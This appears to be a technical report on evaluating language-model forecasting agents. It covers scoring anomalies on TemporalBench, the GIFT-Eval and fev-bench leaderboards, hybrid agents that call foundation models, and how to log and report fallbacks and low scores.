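The probability of getting at most four out of 150 right by guessing is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. This assumes that the system picks each option with equal probability and independently each time. The assumption doesn't hold for a system that always gives the same answer, which can score anything from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how often that answer is right.

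Weng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps in an agent framework can introduce "reasoning noise" when a system has to infer patterns from raw numbers. Noise can explain a fall towards 25 per cent, but not to 0.76 per cent. A score that low means that either the system is following a rule that is almost always wrong or the grader is failing to match its answers to the key.

One possible cause of a score near zero is that questions whose correct answer is "Uncertain" were counted. Weng and colleagues write that they exclude these questions from the accuracy figures, but the percentages fit the full 132 and 150 questions. If they had removed even two of the retail questions, one right answer would appear as 0.77 per cent. In their printed retail example, the right answer to two of the three questions is "Uncertain". If such questions were counted, an agent that always gave a definite answer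 would get all of them wrong.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for CAMEL. The right answer to the third question in the example is "fixed", and CAMEL must have missed nearly all of the questions of that type as well. The plain GPT-4o prompt got 69 of the same 132 questions right, so the answer key can't be completely wrong. CAMEL got 41 right when the prompt described an event. In the printed examples, the right answers are the same with and without the event, so the change probably came from CAMEL's answers or from how the grader read them.

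*TemporalBenchEnv*, a training environment built from TemporalBench's questions, grades an answer by comparing its text with the stored answer after minor clean-up. In TemporalBench's printed examples, the option for a missing seasonal pattern is "none" in questions about the history and "no" in questions about the future. An agent that answered "none" to a question about the future would get no credit, even if it understood the series. It is unclear whether the original TemporalBench grader had this problem.

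The evidence suggests that TimeSeriesScientist gives a fixed default answer. The table shows how many questions without context it answered correctly with each of five language models.

| Series | Questions | Right answers with every model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 132 | 75 | 56.82 |
| Power grid | 150 | 40 | 26.67 |
| Laboratory | 150 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Hospital | 141 | 33 | 23.40 |

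GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Plus would be unlikely to agree this closely if they were choosing the answers. A copying error could explain why the Claude and Gemini results match, as noted earlier, but the other models' results differ on questions about the history. With event descriptions, all five models again have the same numbers, and only the power-grid count changes, from 40 to 41. A fixed rule in the agent's code would produce this pattern. For example, a rule that always answered "fixed" to the seasonality question would do well on shop sales, which have strong cycles, and badly on air pressure in a laboratory, which has none in the printed example.

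The same rule probably produced both the 57 per cent on retail series and the 2.67 per cent on laboratory series, so the higher score is no better evidence of skill. Weng and colleagues use the results with different models to argue that their conclusions hold across models. The choice of model made no difference to this agent on these questions.

Some low scores may come from plausible but wrong assumptions. On retail questions that require context, GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 2.89 per cent. Weng and colleagues call this type of question uniformly challenging, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.88 per cent with the same kind of prompt. One printed question is whether the ratio of peak to median sales is higher when discounts are high. The answer is no, though most people would probably say yes. A model that relied on what usually happens in shops, without calculating anything, could get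 most such questions wrong.

An accuracy score also depends on whether unanswered questions are counted. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the plain prompt and CAMEL each answered 12 of the 132 retail questions with event descriptions (9.09 per cent). Their reported accuracies are 1.52 and 41.67 per cent, which fit two right answers out of all 132 questions for the plain prompt and five out of the 12 answered questions for CAMEL. If those counts are right, the plain prompt and CAMEL would score 1.5 and 3.8 per cent on all questions, or 16.7 and 41.7 per cent on answered questions only.

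An evaluator can sort out most of these cases by counting how often each answer occurs for each right answer.

| What the counts show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Few or no answers | Missing output, or a parser that can't read it |
| Almost always the same option | A default or fixed rule |
| Two options regularly exchanged | Swapped labels |
| Answers that match no option | Different wording from the key |
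| Answers spread over all options regardless of the key | Guessing, with accuracy near chance |

### Exact zeros on TemporalBench's leaderboard

Newer systems can also score zero. TimeCopilot is an agent that selects and combines forecasting models. When it runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it has an accuracy of exactly 0 on TemporalBench's public leaderboard for questions about the future of the laboratory series. TimeClaw, another agent running the same model, scores 64 per cent without event descriptions and 51 per cent with them, so the model can evidently answer these questions.

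The leaderboard also lists no forecasting error values for TimeCopilot on the laboratory series. Together with the zeros, this suggests that the agent returned nothing usable there, so the zeros are weak evidence of how well it understood the series.

On the retail series, TimeCopilot again scores 0 on the questions with event descriptions, but here its forecasts have a mean absolute error of 0.14. It must have returned numbers, so the problem was probably limited to the multiple-choice answers. On power-grid series without context, its accuracy is about 6 per cent, but its forecasting error of 0.24 is lower than that of any GPT-4o system in the original paper. Even if this error covers only some of the series, near-zero accuracy on questions about the future is poor evidence that an agent's numerical forecasts are bad.

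The leaderboard's overall figures don't show these differences. TimeCopilot's accuracy on all questions with event descriptions is 9.8 per cent, which includes the retail and laboratory zeros at full weight. On the other two domains it would be about 19 per cent, which is still below chance. Teams must submit the output for every example, so the maintainers could check whether the zeros are wrong answers or missing ones.

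### What to report with a low score

1. **Validity.** Give the number of runs, the number with usable output and the reasons for the failures. State what score a failed run receives, and whether a disqualified run gets the same one. In the ten-run example, this would be "4 of 10 valid, with the last-value forecast substituted for the other 6".

2. **Skill against named baselines.** Publish the mean skill on valid runs and on all runs, without setting losses to zero. Add how many runs beat, matched and lost to each baseline. The ten-run example has one win, two ties, one loss and six failures, which is more informative than any of its four averages. If the benchmark uses a normalised score, run the last-value and seasonal-naive forecasts through the same formula and print their scores next to the agent's.

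3. **Chance level.** For multiple-choice questions, give the number of options, the number of questions in the denominator and the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. *TemporalBenchEnv* includes both random guessing and this constant answer among its baselines. If an accuracy is far below chance, check the parser and the labels before drawing conclusions about the model.

4. **Spread across seeds.** A seed is one repetition of the same test with different random choices. In Zhou and colleagues' test, AI Scientist v2's valid-run rate was 73.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, which corresponds to 9, 11 and 13 valid runs out of 15 in the three repetitions. A single repetition could therefore have given a rate of 60 per cent or 87 per cent. Four valid runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. Even an exact zero leaves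 room for doubt, since an agent that fails in all of 20 independent runs could still have a success rate of up to 14 per cent.

5. **An achievable ceiling.** A small gain can be most of what was possible. Foster and colleagues added a model that chooses which of an agent's candidate programs to run, and this raised the average score on AIRS-Bench from 0.684 to 0.729. They then estimated the ceiling by running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score, which gave 0.748. The gain of 0.045 was thus about 70 per cent of the available improvement from better choices at that step. For a forecast, the evaluator can simulate series similar to the real ones and score the best possible forecast on them. In the autoregressive example from the section on baselines, perfect knowledge of the process gave a skill of only 0.05 one step ahead, so an agent that scored 0.04 there would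 have done very well.

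## Letting agents call specialised forecasting models

A language model can call a specialised forecasting model instead of writing the forecast itself or programming a forecasting method from scratch. In a hybrid agent, the language model inspects the data, chooses a tool and checks the result, while a statistical model or time-series foundation model calculates the numbers. In the grid-load task, the language model could note the load limit, look for gaps in the readings, call a tool that returns twelve values, and compare them with the limit.

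Chen and colleagues observe that the agents now competing on forecasting leaderboards use strong forecasting models instead of replacing them. Such hybrids are harder to diagnose because, as Xu and colleagues point out, you can't tell from the final error whether the reasoning, the handoff or the numerical model caused a bad forecast. Xu and colleagues also want a hybrid to beat the numerical model it calls. If that model has a skill score of 0.3 and the agent's final forecast has 0.2, the agent has made the forecast worse, even though the final forecast still beats the baseline.

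### TimeSeriesScientist

*TimeSeriesScientist* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind, which uses GPT-4o by default and splits the work between four agents.

1. **The Curator** calculates summary statistics, finds missing values and outliers, and decides how to treat them. It then plots the series and describes its trend and cycle.
2. **The Planner** uses this description to pick candidates from a fixed library of models. It tries several settings for each and keeps the models with the lowest MAPE on a validation period.
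3. **The Forecaster** decides whether to use the best model alone, weight several models by their validation results, or combine them in a way that limits the effect of outliers.
4. **The Reporter** writes up the forecast, its uncertainty and the reasons for each choice.

In one example, the Curator found a strong cycle but no lasting trend in electricity use. The Planner chose ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Prophet (a model that adds up trend and seasonal patterns), and the Forecaster gave more weight to the models that captured the cycle.

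Across eight datasets, the agent's MAE was on average 38.2 per cent lower than that of the best directly prompted language model on each dataset. However, direct forecasts are a weak baseline, and the five language models date from 2024 and 2025. The agent's MAE was on average 10.4 per cent lower than that of statistical models, but linear regression matched or slightly beat the agent at short horizons. The agent was also unreliable on TemporalBench's retail tasks, where it returned a usable forecast less than half the time.

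Two design choices could lead the Planner to pick the wrong model. MAPE favours low forecasts, and the validation period is part of the cleaned series, so a model that handles spikes badly can still look good.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the workflow with parts removed. Without preprocessing, the MAE rose by 41.8 per cent on average, and leaving out the analysis or the search for settings also worsened the results. These steps evidently matter, but none of the tests replaced the language model with fixed rules. An ordinary program that filled gaps, tried every model in the library and averaged the best three might do as well.

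### How GIFT-Eval and fev-bench measure accuracy

Two public leaderboards track the specialised models. GIFT-Eval, from Salesforce, draws on 28 datasets with more than 144,000 series. Its 97 configurations each combine a dataset, a frequency and a range of horizons. For each configuration, the benchmark divides a model's MASE by that of the seasonal-naive forecast. The final score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so a model that scores 1 is as accurate on average as the seasonal-naive forecast. The other leaderboard, fev-bench, reports a skill score against the same baseline across 100 tasks.

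The table gives figures from The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), published in September. The company makes one of the models, t0-beta.

| Model | GIFT-Eval, normalised MASE | fev-bench, skill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 (Google) | 0.667 | 48.7 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM (IBM) | 0.685 | – |
| t0-beta | 0.687 | 46.7 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B (Datadog) | 0.696 | 44.4 |
| TiRex-2 (NXAI) | 0.697 | 45.5 |
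| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | – | 47.3 |

Google Research's *TimesFM-3* announcement came out on 31 August 2026. The model forecasts several related series together in a single pass.

Part of the gap between TimesFM-3's two scores arises because they measure different kinds of forecast. Its normalised MASE of 0.667 on GIFT-Eval, a skill of 33 per cent, measures single-valued forecasts. Its fev-bench score measures forecasts of a range of possible values, and the seasonal-naive forecast is easier to beat at that. On GIFT-Eval's measure for ranges, TimesFM-3 scores 0.456, a skill of 54 per cent.

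Both benchmarks use a baseline that is weak for series without a cycle. Suppose an hourly series is a random walk, the horizon is 24 hours and the seasonal-naive forecast repeats the previous day. Each value it repeats comes from 24 hours before the hour being forecast, while the last observed value comes from only 1 to 24 hours before. Repeating the last value would have a normalised MASE of about 0.69, close to TimesFM-3's average across GIFT-Eval. Anyone applying these scores to their own data should therefore add the last-value forecast as a second baseline.

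The practical gain is clearer in a test on Texas electricity prices, which do have a daily cycle. Macrocosm, a firm that simulates the US grid, used t0-beta to forecast the next day's hourly prices from January 2024 to May 2026. Its average error was $14.46 per megawatt-hour, compared with $23.57 for repeating the latest complete day, giving a skill of 0.39.

### Agents on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard

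The Forecasting Company's comparison leaves out agents, ensembles and fine-tuned models, which hold most of the top places on GIFT-Eval. The leaderboard ranks all entries on each configuration by MASE and averages the ranks. The table combines two snapshots, one from *TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026) and one from *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026).

| Entry | Type | Mean rank, 14 September | Mean rank, 25 September |
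|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE with Synapse | Agentic | 14.9 | 15.4 |
| EXAONE Forecast Agent | Agentic | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| TeeMoE | Language model with forecasting models | – | 20.0 |
| TW3Cast | Router without a language model | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| LS-MoE | Agentic | 19.7 | 20.4 |
| TimesFM-3 | Single foundation model | – | 29.2 |
| Chronos-2 | Single foundation model | 47.2 | 49.7 |

Teams use the label "agentic" for their own, very different systems. STRIDE feeds the internal states of a small language model into a foundation model, while Synapse assigns relative weights to several foundation models. Thierry and Rochet found no public description of how the EXAONE agent works.

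TW3Cast, which uses no language model, came third of 130 entries on 14 September. It uses a fixed table that assigns each configuration a forecasting model or a mixture of models, chosen by testing them on past data. Many of these models were fine-tuned on GIFT-Eval's training data, which gives them an advantage over models applied without retraining.

Mean ranks also exaggerate small differences. On 27 configurations, TW3Cast picks its forecast through a "tournament", which compares a pool of models on past data. When Thierry and Rochet used the tournament on all 97 configurations, the mean rank was 38.0, against 19.4 for the full system. On the 70 configurations where the two differ, the full system's median reduction in error was only 2.0 per cent. Ranks can also get worse when other teams submit new entries, which probably explains why the ranks of all entries in both snapshots worsened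 within eleven days. A high rank shows that a system is competitive, but a buyer needs to know how much it reduces error.

### How well a language model picks the tool

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning*, come closer to isolating the language model's contribution. In their agent, FASE, the language model (Qwen3.8-27B) receives 18 statistics, such as trend strength and the share of missing values, instead of the full series. It also receives a description of each tool. It then picks one of six tools: the seasonal-naive forecast or one of five foundation models.

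After each forecast, FASE scores all six tools against the true values. It stores these scores in a memory of past cases and uses them to train a small neural network that ranks the tools. The language model can use both the memory and the rankings in later choices. The table shows the results on 29 GIFT-Eval configurations.

| Method | Normalised MASE |
|---|---|
| Language model with statistics only | 0.758 |
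| Equal average of the five foundation models | 0.731 |
| Best single foundation model (TiRex-2) | 0.728 |
| Language model with the network's ranking | 0.687 |
| Language model with similar past cases | 0.683 |
| Language model with both (FASE) | 0.679 |

When given only statistics, the language model did worse than four of the five foundation models it could choose from. The five scored between 0.728 and 0.774 on their own, so its choices were about as good as picking one at random. It became useful only once it had a record of which tools had worked. Even with that record, the language model may have added little, because none of the versions lets the network choose the tool without it.

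The gains are also uneven, with more than half of FASE's advantage over TiRex-2 coming from four of the 29 configurations, all of them solar-power data. FASE's error was 6.8 per cent lower than TiRex-2's overall, but about 3.5 per cent lower on the other 25.

FASE may also learn faster in this test than in real use. It completes all the forecasts for one series before starting the next, so it can learn which tool did well in June on one series before forecasting March on another. GIFT-Eval doesn't put the series on a shared timeline, which would prevent this. A company forecasting all its series every day wouldn't have June's results when it forecast March.

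### TeeMoE

TeeMoE is a single system that forecasts from numbers, forecasts with the help of a text, and answers questions about a series. It adds three small sets of trained weights, one for each task, to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. Based on the request, a controller determines how strongly to apply each set and whether the answer comes out as text or through a separate numerical component.

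For a purely numerical forecast, TeeMoE first combines the forecasts of 13 external models. The language model then receives a summary of where they agree and disagree, and shifts the combined forecast:

final forecast = combined forecast + gate × scale × correction

The correction lies between −½ and ½, and the scale converts it into the units of the series. The gate lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the shift when the external models disagree strongly. If the correction is zero, the combined forecast is unchanged.

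Chen and colleagues report the mean GIFT-Eval rank at each stage.

| Stage | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Eight foundation models with equal weights | 31.4 |
| The same eight, weighted by a decision-tree model | 22.6 |
| Blended with a second, ten-model ensemble | 20.7 |
| After the language model's correction | 20.0 |

The decision-tree model brought the largest improvement in rank, and the language model the smallest. As Chen and colleagues note, ranks don't measure the size of the error, so they don't show how much each part contributed to accuracy. Comparing the errors before and after the correction would be more informative.

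The language model matters far more when the request includes text that is essential to the forecast. On Context is Key, where lower scores are better, the combined numerical forecast scored 0.292 without the text, while plain Qwen scored 0.151 with it and TeeMoE scored 0.115. Much of the value therefore comes from giving a capable language model text that the numerical models can't process. On a set of 746 questions about time series, TeeMoE answered 78.6 per cent correctly and plain Qwen 74.9 per cent.

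### Patterns that foundation models miss

An agent that relies on a foundation model also inherits its weaknesses. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on SimpleTimeBench, a set of artificial series from 28 simple processes. Each model receives 208 values and predicts the next 48. The paper did not test TimesFM-3.

Some results are better than the paper's summary suggests. Chronos-2's error was only 1 per cent of the mean forecast's on straight lines, and 3 to 4 per cent on some regular cycles. The summary relies partly on a "mean bias ratio", the share of forecasts that fall on the same side of the true value as the historical mean. This ratio ignores the size of the error, so a forecast that was always slightly too low on a rising line would score 1. Chronos-2's ratio of 0.98 on straight lines can therefore look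 like extreme hedging even though its error there was small.

Chronos-2 fails more clearly on exponential growth. The series has no noise and can be forecast exactly, but Chronos-2's error was still 37 per cent of the last-value forecast's. The true values changed 1.9 times as much per step as Chronos-2 predicted.

The most serious failure is with leading indicators, series that move before the target does. In this test, the model receives a second series that is an exact copy of the target shifted 48 steps ahead. The last 48 values of that series are therefore the correct forecast, and copying them would give an error of zero. On random walks, Chronos-2's error relative to the last-value forecast fell only from 1.02 without the second series to 0.98 with it.

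Ghoroghchian and colleagues found a milder version of this in data from two gauges on the Delaware River, which are about 100 miles apart. Changes at one gauge reach the other roughly 14 hours later. Adding the other gauge's readings reduced the error of a DLinear model with only 840 parameters by 24.2 per cent and that of Chronos-2 by 5.9 per cent. But DLinear, which had been trained on the river data, started from a larger error. Chronos-2 made poor use of the extra readings and was still nearly as accurate, with a MASE of 6.74 compared with 6.69 for DLinear.

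An agent could catch these failures by holding out the last part of the history and comparing the foundation model's forecasts of it with those from a few simple methods.

| Possible problem | Check on the hidden part of the history |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the values |
| Unused leading indicator | Correlate the target with each other series at different delays |
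| Distracting extra series | Run the model with and without them |
| Forecast too flat | Divide the average step of the true values by that of the forecast |

The third check is worthwhile because unrelated series made Moirai and Toto less accurate on straight lines.

Problems with leading indicators may also be easy to fix. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 the same information as known future values, its forecasts were almost perfect. An agent that finds that the target lags the indicator by 14 hours could therefore shift the indicator forward by 14 hours and pass it to the model as a known future input. If the forecast horizon is longer than 14 hours, the shifted indicator covers only the first 14.

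Searching for delays can produce false discoveries. With 20 extra series and 48 possible delays, the agent tests 960 correlations, and about ten would pass a 1 per cent significance threshold by chance alone. The agent should keep an indicator only if it also reduces the error on a later part of the history that the search did not use.

### When an adjustment makes the forecast worse

The more accurate the original forecast is, the easier it is to make worse. Suppose a foundation model's forecast is off by 10 and the agent shifts it by 5. The error becomes 5 if the agent chose the right direction and 15 if it didn't, so the agent only has to be right half the time to keep the average error at 10. If the forecast was off by only 3, the same shift leaves an error of 2 or 8, and the agent has to be right five times out of six to keep the average error at 3.

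Chen and colleagues' survey of time-series agents describes a useful principle from anomaly detection: an agent added to an existing detector should not make its alarms less reliable. In forecasting, the agent can't check whether it has made the forecast less reliable before it answers, because the true values don't exist yet. Xu and colleagues note that a review step can reject a malformed forecast or an inconsistent explanation, but can't verify the prediction.

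The agent therefore needs a reason to change the forecast and a limit on the size of the change. A notice that a cash machine will be closed is a good reason, because the numerical model can't take it into account, but a general feeling that the line looks too flat is not. Liu and colleagues found that MoiraiAgent, which has forecasting and code tools, made the best use of verified information about the future. That result is weak evidence about adjustments made without such information.

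TeeMoE's cap on corrections limits the damage from a bad one, but it would also block a justified drop from normal withdrawals to zero. TeeMoE handles requests with text through a separate route. An agent with only one route could apply a tight cap by default and lift it when a source with a date supports a larger change.

TW3Cast replaces its usual forecast with another only under strict conditions. On recent history, the usual method must have a large error, and the alternative must be at least 10 per cent better on average, better in each of two separate periods, and better at predicting the range of possible values. An agent could apply the same rules before switching tools.

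The evaluator should save the forecast before and after every adjustment and score both. If the adjusted forecasts aren't more accurate over many tasks, the agent should submit the originals.

### A seasonal-naive fallback

A scaffold can guarantee a usable answer by submitting the seasonal-naive forecast whenever a tool crashes or its output fails the format checks. This takes almost no computation, and someone ordering stock or scheduling power stations is usually better off with last week's pattern than with no forecast.

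The drawback is that the valid-output rate no longer reflects failures. An evaluator who substitutes a baseline for a failed run, as recommended earlier, knows that the run failed, but if the scaffold makes the substitution, the grader receives an ordinary forecast. The table shows two agents on 100 tasks, assuming the baseline's error is the same on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
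| Valid-output rate | 100% | 100% |
| Skill on all tasks | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Fallbacks used | 0 | 30 |
| Skill on its own forecasts | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Agent A needs a better forecasting method, while Agent B needs its software fixed. The first two rows are identical, so the difference shows only in a log of the fallbacks. If an update broke Agent B's forecasting tool completely, the agent's skill would fall to zero, but its valid-output rate would stay at 100 per cent.

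The log has to record why the agent submitted a seasonal-naive forecast, because choosing it after a comparison is a forecasting decision, while submitting it after a timeout is a failure. In FASE, this forecast is one of the regular tools, and it can be the right choice. On 4 of the 29 configurations, at least one foundation model had a higher MASE, meaning a larger error, than the seasonal-naive forecast.

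The seasonal-naive forecast is not always available or sensible as a fallback. The grid-load history is too short for one, and last week's sales are a poor guide to this week's if last week was Christmas. The fallback can also break a limit in the instructions, so it needs the same checks as any other forecast.

A sequence of fallbacks is usually better than a single one. If an adjustment fails, the scaffold can submit the foundation model's original forecast. If the model is unavailable, the scaffold can submit the seasonal-naive forecast, or the last value if the history doesn't contain a full seasonal cycle. The scaffold should log each step under its own label, with the error message that triggered it. The evaluator can then publish the share of tasks that ended at each step and set a limit on fallback use, above which the test counts as a software failure regardless of the average score.
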